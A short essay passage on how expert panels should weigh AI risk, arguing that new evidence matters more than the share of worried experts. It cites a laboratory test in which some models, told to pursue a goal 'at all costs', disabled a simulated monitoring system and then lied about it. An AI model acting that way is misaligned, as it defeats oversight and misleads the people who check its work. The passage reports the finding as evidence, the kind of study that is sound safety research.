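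If a panel did all this and raised its figure for concerned experts from 24% to 36%, the models would be no more dangerous than before. The panel should change its estimate of the danger only if the experts it had missed brought new arguments or evidence. Researchers learned from sea-level measurements, for example, that the IPCC had underestimated the rise. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe evidence from a laboratory test in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. A panel has to judge what that test implies about future systems, which it can't do by counting worried experts.
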